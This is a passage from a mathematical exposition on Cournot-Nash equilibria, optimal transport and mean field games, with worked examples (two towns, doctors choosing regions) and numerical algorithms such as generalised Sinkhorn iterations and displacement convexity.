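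The convexity comes from the spread of homes. To grow, town 1 has to attract people from further and further away, who each need a larger inducement than the last. If everybody lived at the midpoint of the road, W would be ½ for every p, and J would be concave for every positive g. Everyone choosing town 0 would then be an equilibrium, and so would everyone choosing town 1, however little people cared for company.

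When g is greater than 1, the liking for company outweighs the spread of homes and the curve turns over. J equals (1 − g)/2 at both ends and (1 − g)/4 in the middle, which is now the higher value. There are three equilibria:

- At p = 0 and p = 1 everyone is in one town. With g = 2 and p = 1, for example, even the person living at 0, who has the longest journey, pays 1 − 2 = −1 in town 1. She would pay 0 if she stayed at home alone.
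- At p = ½ the two towns offer the same company, so everybody goes to the nearer one. This is an equilibrium for every g, although for g > 1 it is where J is largest.

The even split satisfies the first-order condition, as a minimiser does, and whether one player can gain by deviating depends only on that condition. When g = 1, J is zero everywhere and every split is an equilibrium.

Nobody can stop halfway between the two towns, so the population can pass from one to the other only by changing how many people are in each. All the available paths are therefore mixtures. Attraction behaves differently on a line, where people can approach one another gradually.

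### Adding a charge in one town

The symmetry of the game hides one possibility, which is an equilibrium that is a minimum of J only locally. Take g = 2 and let everyone in town 1 pay a fixed charge of 0.2. The charge adds 0.2p to the energy, so

J(p) = −(p² − p + ½) + 0.2p = −p² + 1.2p − 0.5.

The slope is 1.2 − 2p. It is positive at p = 0, zero at p = 0.6 and negative at p = 1, so all three are equilibria. At p = 0.6 the boundary person lives at 0.4, and their cost is 0.6 + 0.2 − 1.2 = −0.4 in town 1 and 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 in town 0.

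| Share in town 1 | J | Kind of point | What happens after a small disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | Global minimum | The population returns |
| 0.6 | −0.14 | Maximum | The population leaves for one end or the other |
| 1 | −0.3 | Local minimum | The population returns |

Minimising J finds only the first of these three equilibria. The last column of the table doesn't support treating the minimiser as the equilibrium that matters.

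To fill in that column, suppose everyone sees the current p and then chooses the town that would be cheaper for her if p stayed the same. Town 1 is cheaper for people living beyond 1.6 − 2p, so the share who choose it is 2p − 0.6, or the nearest end of the interval if this falls outside 0 to 1. The distance from 0.6 doubles each time. If one person in a hundred strays to town 1, the shares run

0.61, 0.62, 0.64, 0.68, 0.76, 0.92, 1,

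and if one in a hundred strays the other way, town 1 empties just as quickly. At p = 1, on the other hand, a fifth of the population can move to town 0 by mistake and they will all return in the next round. The same is true of up to three tenths at p = 0. Larger accidents take a few rounds to repair, but the population always goes back to town 1 from any share above 0.6 and to town 0 from any share below it.

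So the local minimum is as safe against small disturbances as the global one, and a population that starts there will stay unless more than 40 per cent of the people move together. If the charge is a real expense, such as a ferry fare, the population is worse off there, with an average cost of −1.3 compared with −1.5 in town 0. A charge above 1 would remove this equilibrium, since the person living at 0 would then prefer to be alone in town 0.

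### Why best replies go downhill, and when they overshoot

There is a simple reason why minima of J are stable here and maxima are not. Let B(p) be the share who would choose town 1 if they all expected p. As long as B(p) lies strictly between 0 and 1,

B(p) − p = −½ J′(p).

The people who want to switch live between the current boundary and the point where the two towns cost the same. Since homes are evenly spread, the number of these people is proportional to J′(p), the difference in cost between the towns for the person at the boundary. Best replies are therefore steps downhill on J, even though the players don't know J.

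Best replies can overshoot an equilibrium. Without the charge, B(p) − ½ = g(p − ½), so for g between 0 and 1 a deviation from the even split shrinks by the factor g in each round. Now let g = −2, so that people dislike company. Then J is 3(p² − p + ½), which is strictly convex, and the even split is the only equilibrium. Yet a deviation doubles and changes sign in each round. From 0.6 the share goes to 0.3, then to 0.9, and after that it alternates between 0 and 1. If a randomly chosen half of the population revises its choices in each round, the deviation halves instead, and the population converges to the even split. Whether a minimum is stable under best replies thus depends on how many people react at once as well as on the shape of J.

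Blanchet and Carlier describe a more cautious adjustment for populations whose actions fill a region of space. From a distribution νₖ, the next one minimises

W₂²(νₖ, ν)/(2τ) + J(ν),

where W₂² is the transport cost for squared distance and τ is the length of a time step. The first term penalises large moves. As τ goes to zero, the scheme formally becomes a continuous motion in which each player changes her action in the direction that reduces her own cost fastest, and J falls along the way. In numerical runs with logarithmic crowding, Blanchet and Carlier reached the same equilibrium from an even spread and from a distribution with two separate bumps. They expect convergence to the equilibrium when the minimiser is unique and some further conditions hold.

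That scheme needs actions that people can change gradually, so it does not work for two towns. If a share h of the people move from one town to the other, W₂² is h, because they all travel a distance of one. The penalty is then h/(2τ), whereas J falls by at most h times its steepest slope. For small enough τ, the penalty always exceeds the fall in J, so nobody moves, wherever the population starts.

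### What the players pay in total

The social cost counts the company term in full, where J counts half:

SC(p) = W(p) + 2E(p) = (1 − 2g)(p² − p + ½).

J changes from convex to concave at g = 1, but the social cost does so at g = ½. Between these two values, the only equilibrium is the division of the population with the highest social cost.

| Strength of company | Equilibria | Minimisers of J | Social optimum |
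|---|---|---|---|
| 0 < g < ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| ½ < g < 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 or 1 |
| g > 1 | 0, ½, 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 or 1 |

Take g = ¾. In the even split, people travel ¼ on average and gain ⅜ from company, for a social cost of −⅛. If everyone went to town 1, they would travel ½ on average and gain ¾, for a lower social cost of −¼. This is not an equilibrium, because the person living at 0 has a cost of 1 − ¾ = ¼ and could reduce it to 0 by staying at home. Her near neighbours would also do better in town 0, and one eighth of the population leaves at once. That makes town 1 less attractive, so more people leave, and the population drifts back to the even split. The social cost rises as they leave because each person considers the company she loses but not the company that others lose when she goes.

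A planner who gathered everyone in town 1 would minimise the average cost, but people living within 5/16 of town 0, nearly a third of the population, would be worse off than in the even split.

*Cournot-Nash equilibrium and optimal transport in a dynamic setting* (2020) draws the same contrast for players who act over several periods. The planner's problem adds ∫ V[ν] dν to the transport cost, while the competitive problem adds E(ν) instead.

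### Deriving the corrective tax

A planner can try to close the gap by charging people for the effects they ignore. In the two-town game the difference between social cost and potential is

SC(p) − J(p) = −g(p² − p + ½),

which has the same form as the energy of the company term. Its first variation is −g(1 − p) in town 0 and −gp in town 1. The corrective tax is therefore a subsidy: everybody receives g times the share of the population in her town. Taxed players behave as though g had doubled, and the potential of their game is the social cost itself. The planner can recover the money through an equal levy on everyone, which affects nobody's choice.

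At g = ¾ the subsidised game is the untaxed game with g = 1.5. As intended, having everyone in town 0 is now an equilibrium, and so is having everyone in town 1. But p = ½ is still an equilibrium. If the population is evenly split when the subsidy begins, the cost is the same in both towns and nobody has a reason to move. The even split is no longer stable, though, since a small deviation now grows by half in each round. Blanchet and Carlier allow for this by noting that taxed players may reach only a stationary point of the social cost. Here the even split is the stationary point with the highest social cost.

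The trouble comes from letting the subsidy follow the current shares. Suppose the planner instead picks town 1 and promises a fixed payment of ¼ to anyone who goes there, which is just enough to keep the person living at 0. The potential becomes

¼(p² − p + ½) − ¼p,

with slope ½(p − 1). This is negative for every p below 1, so everyone in town 1 is the only equilibrium, and best replies lead there from any starting point. The planner has to know the optimum in advance and choose between two equally good towns, neither of which the variable subsidy requires.

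The general formula comes from the same calculation. With the holiday game's crowding cost f and company cost k,

SC(ν) − J(ν) = ∫ ( f(ν(y))ν(y) − F(ν(y)) ) dy + ½ ∬ k(y,z) dν(y) dν(z).

The geography term v appears in both and cancels, as does the cost of travel. Since F′ = f, the derivative of s f(s) − F(s) is f(s) + s f′(s) − f(s) = s f′(s). The tax is therefore

Tax[ν](y) = ν(y) f′(ν(y)) + ∫ k(y,z) dν(z),

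up to a constant. One more visitor at y raises the crowding cost there by f′ for each of the people already present, and their density is ν(y). The integral is what her choice of y costs all the others through their distance from her. In the two-town game only the integral remains, and it equals −g times the town's share.

The 2012 preprint by Blanchet and Carlier and *Cournot-Nash Equilibria and Optimal transport* (Carlier and Blanchet, 2013) both give the first term of the tax as f(ν)ν − F(ν). This is the integrand of SC − J before differentiation, which is a cost per unit of area, whereas a tax has to be a cost per person. Their interaction term is right, including the extension to costs that arise among m + 1 players at a time, where the tax is m times the player's own interaction cost.

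A small example shows that the difference matters. Suppose people choose between two beaches of length one, with no travel costs and no liking for company. Each visitor's cost is the density on her beach, plus ½ if she chooses the second. In equilibrium, ¾ of the people go to the first beach, and everyone's cost is ¾. The average cost is lowest, at about 0.719, when ⅝ go to the first beach. The correct tax, which here equals the density, produces this division. The printed formula gives a tax of half the square of the density, which sends ⅔ of the people to the first beach, at an average cost of about 0.722.

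With logarithmic crowding, f(s) = log s, the correct first term is 1 everywhere. A uniform tax doesn't change where players go, so selfish players already respond correctly to crowding and misjudge only the value of their company to others. With the printed expression, the first term would instead be ν(y), which would needlessly discourage players from choosing dense places.

### The cost of anarchy

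Blanchet and Carlier measure the loss from selfish choice by the cost of anarchy, defined as the largest social cost of any equilibrium divided by the smallest social cost of any distribution. They computed it for one example on a line, where the equilibrium and the optimum are both unique, and found about 1.8, so the equilibrium's social cost is about 80 per cent above the minimum. Their earlier draft gives the same number beside a different plot, in which the optimum is more concentrated around the centre than the equilibrium, as one would expect if people undervalue the company they provide. The figure of 1.8 is for one example and is not a bound for this class of games.

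The ratio also depends on where one puts the zero of cost, which has no effect on anybody's behaviour. In the two-town game at g = ¾ it would be (−⅛)/(−¼) = ½, which makes no sense as a measure of loss. One can avoid negative costs by charging people g times the share of the population in the other town, instead of rewarding them for the share in their own. This adds g to every cost. The even split then costs ¼ + g/2 and a single town costs ½, so whenever g is at least ½ the cost of anarchy is

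(¼ + g/2) / ½ = ½ + g.

At g = ¾ the ratio is 1.25. For g > 1 the formula still holds and grows without limit, but it now describes an unstable equilibrium. At g = 2 the worst equilibrium has 2.5 times the optimal cost, while both stable equilibria are optimal. *Cournot-Nash equilibrium and optimal transport in a dynamic setting* also refers to the worst equilibrium, but its formula takes the maximum only over minimisers of the potential. By that definition the ratio at g = 2 is 1. The two definitions agree when every equilibrium is a minimiser, and otherwise one should say which is meant.

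### Transport as a tool for the planner

Optimal transport describes what selfish players do in these calculations, but a planner can use it too. For any p, the planner would also choose the plan that minimises total travel, and only the best value of p differs. *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* builds on this idea for drivers, owners of electric vehicles who need a charging station, and operators of small aircraft. Each person attaches her own value to each of a finite number of outcomes and reaches an outcome by using resources that slow down as more people use them and may have a fixed capacity.

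Once the planner has fixed how many people use each strategy, assigning people to strategies is a semi-discrete transport problem, with a continuum of people on one side and a finite list of strategies on the other. The Kantorovich potentials reduce to one number for each strategy. These numbers divide the space of valuations into regions, as the point 1 − p divides the road between the two towns. The planner must also choose how many people use each strategy. If a resource used by s people costs each of them ℓ(s), and a person's utility is the value of her outcome minus her congestion cost, this choice is a convex problem whenever sℓ(s) is convex for every resource.

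The planner can then achieve the optimum by charging for each resource. One part of the price is the marginal congestion cost that a user imposes on others, sℓ′(s), which is the correct form of Blanchet and Carlier's first term. The other part is a price for scarce capacity. In the two-town game with g = 0, suppose town 1 has room for only 30 per cent of the people. The places should go to those living beyond 0.7. The person at 0.7 saves 0.4 by going to town 1 instead of town 0, so an entry price of 0.4 leads exactly those people to choose town 1.

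These results assume that congestion costs do not fall as the number of users rises, so they exclude towns that become more attractive as they fill up. In the two-town game, each resident of a town with share s bears a cost of g(1 − s), and the total sg(1 − s) is concave. If sℓ(s) is instead convex and no capacity binds, every stationary point of the planner's problem is an optimum, and marginal-cost prices eliminate bad equilibria like the even split.

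## Doctors choosing where to practise: crowding strong enough to make the cost convex

In the two-town game, minimising J misses some equilibria once people's liking for company outweighs the spread of their homes. Crowding has the opposite effect because it adds a convex term to J. If crowding is strong enough, J is convex and every equilibrium minimises it.

Blanchet and colleagues study this in a finite model of doctors who choose where to practise. A doctor's type xᵢ is her region of origin, and a share μᵢ of all doctors come from there. Her action yⱼ is the place where she settles. The coupling is now a table of numbers γᵢⱼ, the share of doctors who come from xᵢ and settle at yⱼ, so that row i adds up to μᵢ and column j to νⱼ. A doctor from xᵢ who settles at yⱼ pays

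cᵢⱼ + fⱼ(νⱼ) + Σₗ kⱼₗνₗ.

As in the holiday game, the three terms are the cost of moving, a crowding cost and a cost of being far from other doctors. Since k is symmetric, the game has an interaction energy E.

Suppose, for example, that 80 per cent of doctors come from the north and 20 per cent from the south, and that moving costs 0.2. Crowding costs each doctor the share of doctors in her region, and distance costs her g times the share in the other region. If a share p practise in the north, then

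J(p) = 0.2|p − 0.8| + ½ + (g − 1)p(1 − p).

With g = ½, the equilibrium is p = 0.7. One northern doctor in eight moves south, and northern doctors pay 0.85 in either region. Larger values of g give different results:

| g | Equilibrium values of p | Minimiser of J | Is E convex? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Yes |
| 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | No |
| 1.5 | 0, 0.3 and 1 | 1 | No |

### When E is convex, every equilibrium minimises J

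Let γ be an equilibrium with action distribution ν. Let Vⱼ be the crowding and interaction cost at yⱼ. In equilibrium the numbers −Vⱼ are optimal prices on the places, so the lower bound used earlier to differentiate W_c gives, for any other action distribution ρ,

W_c(μ,ρ) − W_c(μ,ν) ≥ −Σⱼ Vⱼ(ρⱼ − νⱼ).

If E is convex, it lies above its tangents, and Vⱼ is its slope in the direction of νⱼ:

E(ρ) − E(ν) ≥ Σⱼ Vⱼ(ρⱼ − νⱼ).

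Adding the two inequalities gives J(ρ) ≥ J(ν), so ν minimises J. Blanchet and Carlier prove the same result for a continuum of actions.

If E is strictly convex, so is J, because W_c is convex. J then has at most one minimiser, since an even mixture of two different minimisers would have a lower value than either. All equilibria therefore share one action distribution. E is strictly convex, for instance, if doctors care only about moving and crowding, and the crowding cost at each place strictly increases as it fills.

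The result determines how many doctors practise in each place, but not always which doctors. If moving were free, northern and southern doctors could swap places and still be in equilibrium. Under the twist condition and the other assumptions that make equilibria pure, ν determines the coupling, so there is at most one equilibrium.

### How much crowding is enough

To compare crowding with attraction, return to a continuum of places and let the crowding cost equal the density, f(s) = s. Take two action distributions ν and ρ and set h = ρ − ν. Along the mixtures of ν and ρ, the second derivative of E is

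∫ h(y)² dy + ∬ k(y,z) h(y) h(z) dy dz.

The second term may be negative. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits its size:

|∬ k(y,z) h(y) h(z) dy dz| ≤ (∬ k²)^½ (∬ h(y)² h(z)² dy dz)^½ = (∬ k²)^½ ∫ h² dy.

The second derivative is therefore at least (1 − (∬ k²)^½) ∫ h² dy. It is positive whenever h is not zero and

∬ k(y,z)² dy dz < 1.

Under this condition E is strictly convex, and adding any further non-decreasing crowding cost keeps it strictly convex. Blanchet and colleagues, and Blanchet and Carlier in their later paper, omit the square root from the bound. This understates the possible effect of attraction but leaves the threshold unchanged, because a number is below one exactly when its square root is.

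In the finite model the condition becomes Σ kⱼₗ² < 1, and whether it holds depends on how crowding is measured. If every town is divided into ten districts and each doctor's crowding cost is still the share of doctors in her district, crowding costs fall to about a tenth, the cost of distance hardly changes, and Σ kⱼₗ² grows about a hundredfold. To describe the same game on a finer map, the crowding cost has to be based on the density of doctors instead of their share.

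The condition is sufficient for E to be convex, but not necessary. On the coast road, where k(y,z) = (y − z)², the integral of k² is 1/15, so the test holds for company mattering up to √15, or about 3.9, times as much. E stays convex up to a factor of six. In the example with two regions, the sum is 2g², so the test requires g < 0.71, but E is convex up to g = 1.

The test becomes exact in both cases if we first make k average to zero in each variable by adding a function of y alone and a function of z alone. These additions leave the double integral unchanged because ν and ρ have the same total mass, so h adds up to zero. On the coast road, k becomes −2(y − ½)(z − ½), and the integral of its square is 1/36, which gives the factor of six. For the doctors, the new sum is g².

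### Uniqueness without a potential

Lasry and Lions found a condition for uniqueness that involves V directly and doesn't require an energy. V is monotone if

∫ (V[ν₁] − V[ν₂]) d(ν₁ − ν₂) ≥ 0

for every pair of action distributions, and strictly monotone if equality holds only when ν₁ = ν₂. Roughly, places that gain players must on balance become more costly than places that lose them.

Blanchet and Carlier adapt Lasry and Lions's proof to games with types. Let γ₁ and γ₂ be equilibria with action distributions ν₁ and ν₂. Given ν₁, the players in γ₁ all have their cheapest actions, so their total cost would be no lower if they behaved as in γ₂:

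∫ c dγ₁ + ∫ V[ν₁] dν₁ ≤ ∫ c dγ₂ + ∫ V[ν₁] dν₂.

The same holds with the two equilibria exchanged. When one adds the two inequalities, the transport costs cancel and leave

∫ (V[ν₁] − V[ν₂]) d(ν₁ − ν₂) ≤ 0.

If V is strictly monotone, this forces ν₁ = ν₂.

When V comes from an energy E, monotonicity is equivalent to convexity of E. Along the mixtures νₜ = (1 − t)ν₀ + tν₁, the slope of E is ∫ V[νₜ] d(ν₁ − ν₀). E is convex if this slope never falls as t increases, which is what monotonicity requires for any two points on the path. *Mean Field Games of Controls* (2022) notes this equivalence, and also that this monotonicity neither implies nor follows from the corresponding condition for displacement convexity. *Learning in nonatomic games, Part I* (Hadikhanloo, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) states the equivalence for finitely many actions, using payoffs rather than costs, so the potential is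 concave. It adds that every equilibrium of a monotone game is neutrally stable, meaning that if a small group deviates, its members do no better on average than those who keep to the equilibrium.

Monotonicity covers more games than convexity of E does, because it doesn't require k to be symmetric. The double integral of k(y,z)h(y)h(z) depends only on the average of k(y,z) and k(z,y). Adding to k a function a with a(y,z) = −a(z,y) can therefore leave the game without an energy, but the game remains monotone.

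Pure crowding is the standard monotone case. The main class of examples in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Independent Learning in Static Mean-Field Games* (2025) is games in which each action's payoff depends only on how many players take that action, and never rises with that number. *On non-uniqueness and uniqueness of solutions in finite-horizon mean field games* (2017) describes monotonicity conditions as a form of aversion to crowds.

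Attraction violates the condition for the same reason that it makes E non-convex. If there is no crowding and k is zero between players at the same place, the integral for one population gathered at y and another at z equals −2k(y,z), which is negative whenever being apart has a positive cost.

As in the two-town game, there may then be several equilibria. In *On non-unique solutions in mean field games*, Hajek and Livesay (2019) study a game in which players switch between two states over time and want to follow the crowd. The game has several mean field equilibria, but only one equilibrium when the number of players is finite. Hajek and Livesay give evidence that, as the number of players grows, the equilibria that players reach in the limit are those that are stable under best responses.

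*On monotonicity conditions for Mean Field Games* (2022) stresses that a game without monotonicity may still have a single equilibrium, and proposes two alternative conditions. The doctors' game has a single equilibrium when g = 1.1. E is slightly concave, but the gain from joining the larger group is smaller than the cost of moving, so everyone stays at home.

### Noisy choices

Even when J is convex, minimising it can be slow, because every evaluation of W_c requires solving a transport problem. Blanchet and colleagues avoid this by adding an entropy term with a small weight ε. They minimise

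Σ cᵢⱼγᵢⱼ + ε Σ γᵢⱼ(ln γᵢⱼ − 1) + E(ν)

over all tables whose rows add up to μᵢ. The new term is lower for tables that spread the doctors out. It makes the problem smooth, and if E is convex there is exactly one solution, including who goes where.

Write Ψᵢⱼ for the full individual cost. The derivative of the objective with respect to γᵢⱼ is Ψᵢⱼ + ε ln γᵢⱼ, and at a minimum it must be the same for every place in row i. Therefore

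γᵢⱼ = aᵢ exp(−Ψᵢⱼ/ε),

where aᵢ makes the row add up to μᵢ. Doctors no longer all choose the cheapest place, but they choose cheaper places more often. With ε = 0.1, a place that costs 0.1 more attracts fewer doctors by a factor of e, about 2.7. Economists call this logit choice. It also results if each doctor does choose the cheapest place, but her costs include private random terms proportional to ε. These terms must have a Gumbel distribution. Blanchet and colleagues call them logistic, which is the distribution of the difference between two of them.

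The mistakes are small when ε is small. For given costs, logit choice minimises a doctor's expected cost minus ε times the entropy of her choice. With n places this entropy lies between 0 and ln n, so her expected cost is at most ε ln n above the lowest possible cost. Every limit of noisy equilibria as ε goes to zero is therefore an ordinary equilibrium. Hadikhanloo and colleagues prove this for players of a single type, with entropy or other regularising terms.

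However, a large ε can hide equilibria. In the two-region example with g = 1.5, the energy contributes −1 to the second derivative of the objective in p, and the entropy term adds at least 4ε. The second derivative is therefore positive whenever ε is above ¼, so the noisy game has a single equilibrium, although the original game has three.

### The scaling iterations

Suppose first that there is no interaction term. Let Kᵢⱼ = exp(−cᵢⱼ/ε) and look for a solution of the form γᵢⱼ = aᵢKᵢⱼbⱼ. Start with every bⱼ equal to one and repeat two steps:

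1. Rescale the rows so that they add up to the given shares: aᵢ = μᵢ / Σⱼ Kᵢⱼbⱼ.
2. Compute sⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢKᵢⱼ, solve νⱼ = sⱼ exp(−fⱼ(νⱼ)/ε) for νⱼ, and set bⱼ = exp(−fⱼ(νⱼ)/ε).

The equation in the second step has exactly one solution, because its left side increases with νⱼ and its right side does not. A few steps of Newton's method find it. If ν were given in advance, the second step would set bⱼ = νⱼ/sⱼ instead, and the method would be Sinkhorn's algorithm, which is the usual one for transport with an entropy term.

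The two regions with g = ½ and ε = 0.1 illustrate the iterations. With only two regions, the distance cost ½(1 − νⱼ) is a constant minus ½νⱼ, which cancels half of the crowding cost. We can therefore drop the interaction and use fⱼ(νⱼ) = ½νⱼ. K is 1 for staying and e⁻² ≈ 0.135 for moving.

In the first row step, 88 per cent of each group stay at home, because 1/1.135 ≈ 0.88. This puts 0.728 of all doctors in the north. In the crowding step, the equation for the north is ν = 0.728 exp(−5ν). Its solution is 0.230, so the northern factor b is exp(−1.15) ≈ 0.316. The southern factor is 0.504. The new values of νⱼ do not add up to one, but the next row step brings the total back to one.

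| Round | Share in the north after the row step | New factor b, north | New factor b, south |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.728 | 0.316 | 0.504 |
| 2 | 0.674 | 0.168 | 0.337 |
| 3 | 0.642 | 0.114 | 0.256 |
| Limit | 0.598 | 0.050 | 0.134 |

The share settles at 0.598 after about fifteen rounds. This is well below the exact equilibrium of 0.7, because noise of 0.1 is large compared with a moving cost of 0.2. With ε = 0.01 the limit is 0.682, and with ε = 0.001 it is 0.698. The error is roughly ε ln 7, because northern doctors stay at odds of seven to one only if their total cost is lower in the north by that amount.

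Greater accuracy takes more rounds. Near the solution, each round shrinks the error in the factors to about 0.72 of its previous size when ε = 0.1, but only to between 0.94 and 0.97 when ε = 0.01.

An interaction term that passes the Cauchy-Schwarz test needs a third step. Blanchet and colleagues add the part ½νⱼ² of the crowding energy to the interaction energy, which is enough to make the sum convex, and handle the sum in this step. This couples the equations for the different places, but Newton's method still solves them in a few iterations. The general procedure is Gabriel Peyré's extension of an older algorithm by Dykstra. Before repeating a step, the algorithm divides out the factor that step contributed last time. (In the printed formula for these corrections, the index n − 1 of the earlier correction should be n − L, where L is the number of different steps.) Peyré, and later Chizat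 and colleagues, proved convergence when each term is convex and a technical condition holds.

### Experiments, and interactions that are not convex

In their main test, Blanchet and colleagues use the travel cost |x − y|², a crowding energy Σ νⱼ⁸, the interaction 10⁻⁴|y − z|² and a geography term |y − 9|⁴. As ε falls from 10 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, the table γ goes from very diffuse to concentrated near the graph of a map, as expected because the exact equilibrium is pure.

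They then vary the exponent p in the travel cost |x − y|ᵖ from 0.1 to 64, on a grid of 500 points in [0, 16], using the smallest ε that works for each cost. The distribution of types has two separate bumps. For p ≤ 1, the players' actions fill a single interval. For large p, the cost of long journeys is so high that the distribution of actions stays close to that of types. The pattern is similar with cubic interactions on [0, 10], and on an 80 × 80 grid in the plane.

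The last set of experiments has two populations, each with its own types and travel costs, that crowd each other through an extra energy Σ (νⱼ¹ + νⱼ²)ʳ. Both want to be near y = 10, but they separate more as r increases.

The convexity test does not cover the main example. The eighth power is nearly flat near zero, so crowding adds very little to the cost in sparsely populated places, where even a weak liking for company makes E non-convex. Blanchet and colleagues handle such cases by replacing the interaction energy with its linear approximation. Given the current distribution νⁿ, they fix the interaction cost at Vⱼⁿ = Σₗ kⱼₗνₗⁿ, solve the resulting convex problem with the two steps above, and take its solution as νⁿ⁺¹. Doctors thus respond fully to crowding and moving costs, but judge their distance from other doctors by where those doctors were in the previous round. The scheme needed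 fewer iterations and less computing time than the three-step method.

Blanchet and colleagues have no proof that this scheme converges, but they note that if it does, the limit is an equilibrium. For interactions by squared distance, the objective falls in every round until the distribution stops changing, and every limit point is a noisy equilibrium. This is because the interaction energy is then a multiple of the variance, which is concave along mixtures, so its linear approximation at νⁿ lies above it and touches it there. Each round therefore minimises an objective that lies above the true one and equals it at νⁿ, so the true one cannot rise. This argument fails for the cubic interaction, whose energy is neither convex nor concave.

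The scheme can also converge to an equilibrium that does not minimise J. In the two-region example with g = 1.5 and no noise, starting from p = 0.8 gives 0.85, 0.925 and then 1, which minimises J. Starting from p = 0.2 gives 0.15, 0.075 and then 0, which is also an equilibrium, but J is 0.12 higher there.

### Later algorithms

*A variational formulation of a Multi-Population Mean Field Games with non-local interactions* (2024) applies the same combination of linearisation and generalised Sinkhorn steps to several populations that move over time, whose interaction makes the problem slightly non-convex. Another way to use the linear approximation is to move only part of the way towards its solution. *Generalized conditional gradient and learning in potential mean field games* (Bonnans, Lavigne and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows that this amounts to fictitious play, in which players respond to a running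 average of past behaviour. If round k has weight 2/(k + 2), the potential converges at a rate of 1/k, and the amount players could still gain by deviating falls at a rate of 1/√k.

Kazeykina, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Entropic optimal transport with congestion aversion*, use such partial steps inside Sinkhorn's algorithm to route drones back to logistics centres. Their congestion penalty is convex and depends on the whole coupling, because drones crowd one another on the way. With finitely many states and a bounded penalty, the error of the outer iteration shrinks by at least a fixed factor in each round. They also prove that a continuous-time version of the inner steps converges exponentially. In their simulations, on a 60 × 41 grid with ε = 0.1, some drones go to a more distant centre because of the penalty. A planner makes all the choices, given the drones' starting points and the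 number each centre receives. They leave an equilibrium version for future work.

For monotone games, the strongest recent result needs neither a potential nor noise. Bayraktar, Ekren and colleagues (2026), in *Kullback-Leibler Mirror-Prox for Measure-Valued Variational Inequalities and Mean-Field Equilibria*, update the population twice in each round. From the current distribution νₖ they first form a prediction, and then use the costs at the prediction to update νₖ itself:

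ν̃ₖ(y) ∝ νₖ(y) exp(−λV[νₖ](y)), νₖ₊₁(y) ∝ νₖ(y) exp(−λV[ν̃ₖ](y)).

Each update only reweights the places, so there is no transport problem or best response to compute. Suppose that V is monotone and changes at most in proportion to the distance between distributions, and that the step λ is small enough. If the algorithm starts from an even spread over n places, the average ν̄ of the first K predictions satisfies

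∫ V[ρ] d(ν̄ − ρ) ≤ ln n / (λK) for every distribution ρ.

If the right-hand side were zero, this inequality would characterise the equilibria exactly. Entropy here controls only the size of the steps, so it does not shift the limit as it did for the doctors. The comparable bound of Hadikhanloo and colleagues, for a method with one update per round, falls only as 1/√K. However, all players in Bayraktar and colleagues' model have the same costs, so the model does not cover doctors from different regions.

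Without monotonicity, the guarantees are weaker. *A Generalized Sinkhorn Algorithm for Mean-Field Schrödinger Bridge* (2026) considers a population that must move from one given distribution to another under random noise while its members interact. It proves convergence only when the algorithm starts close enough to a solution and its updates bring nearby distributions closer together. Weak interaction helps to ensure the second condition.

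## Crowding and attraction on a line: convexity that appears when players are moved

Suppose that players choose points on a line and are penalised for being apart by k(y,z) = a(y − z)², with a > 0. As on the coast road, the interaction energy is then a times the variance of their actions. It is zero if everyone is at 0 or everyone is at 1, but an even mixture of these two populations has energy a/4. If everyone instead moves from 0 to 1 together, they are all at ½ halfway through, and the energy is still zero.

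McCann (1997), in *A Convexity Principle for Interacting Gases*, based a second notion of convexity on this contrast. He studied a gas whose particles attract one another and resist compression. Its energy is not convex along mixtures, but it is convex along paths that move the particles. McCann used this to prove that the gas has a state of least energy, which is unique except that the whole gas can be shifted. Blanchet, Mossay and Santambrogio (2016), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium for a Spatial Model of Social Interactions*, call the two kinds of path vertical and horizontal, because mixing raises or lowers the graph of the density at each point, while moving people slides it sideways.

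### Displacement convexity

Let the travel cost be c(x,y) = C(x − y) with C strictly convex, and let μ have a density. For any two action distributions ν and ρ there are then unique optimal maps T₀ and T₁ that take people's homes to their actions. Both maps are non-decreasing, so people stay in the same order. At a time t between 0 and 1, put the player who lives at x at

T_t(x) = (1 − t)T₀(x) + tT₁(x),

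and let ν_t be the resulting distribution of players. A function of the action distribution is displacement convex if its value at ν_t is a convex function of t, whatever ν and ρ are. It is strictly displacement convex if, whenever ν and ρ differ, its values in between lie strictly below the straight line that joins the values at the two ends.

On a line, this path does not depend on μ, the distribution of where people live. The player at each percentile of ν moves at constant speed to the same percentile of ρ. In the plane, the path does depend on μ, as the next section explains.

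### The four parts of the potential

Blanchet and Carlier take both types and actions from the interval [0,1]. They assume that the crowding cost f is increasing, the geography cost v is convex, and k is smooth, symmetric and convex in the pair (y,z). Each part of J is then displacement convex.

For the transport cost, T_t is one way of taking μ to ν_t, so

W_c(μ,ν_t) ≤ ∫ C(x − T_t(x)) dμ(x) ≤ (1 − t)W_c(μ,ν) + tW_c(μ,ρ).

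Because C is strictly convex, the second inequality holds, and it is strict for t between 0 and 1 unless ν and ρ are the same.

The geography and company terms become integrals over players instead of places:

∫ v(T_t(x)) dμ(x) and ½ ∬ k(T_t(x), T_t(x′)) dμ(x) dμ(x′).

Each player's position is linear in t, so both integrands are convex in t. With squared distance, for example, the gap between two players changes at a constant rate, so its square is convex in t.

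The crowding term takes more work. Consider a small group of mass m that occupies a stretch of length ℓ. Its density is m/ℓ and its crowding energy is ℓF(m/ℓ). The second derivative of this energy with respect to ℓ is

m² f′(m/ℓ)/ℓ³,

which is not negative because f is increasing. Both ends of the stretch move at constant speed, so ℓ is linear in t and the group's energy is convex in t. For the whole population, the same argument is a change of variables. Since ν_t(T_t(x)) T_t′(x) = μ(x), we have

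∫ F(ν_t(y)) dy = ∫ F( μ(x)/T_t′(x) ) T_t′(x) dx,

and the integrand on the right is convex in T_t′(x), which is linear in t.

| Part of J | Along mixtures | Along displaced paths |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Convex | Strictly convex |
| Geography, if v is convex | Linear | Convex |
| Company, if k is convex | Often not convex | Convex |
| Crowding | Convex | Convex |

J is therefore strictly displacement convex and, as with strict convexity along mixtures, it has at most one minimiser.

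This argument does not depend on how strongly people like company. On the coast road, E stops being convex along mixtures if company matters more than six times as much, but J remains strictly displacement convex. But displacement convexity can fail where ordinary convexity holds. If a swamp separates two pleasant beaches, v is not convex, and people who move gradually from one beach to the other have to pass through the swamp. The geography term is still linear along mixtures, whatever v is.

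### From an equilibrium to the minimum

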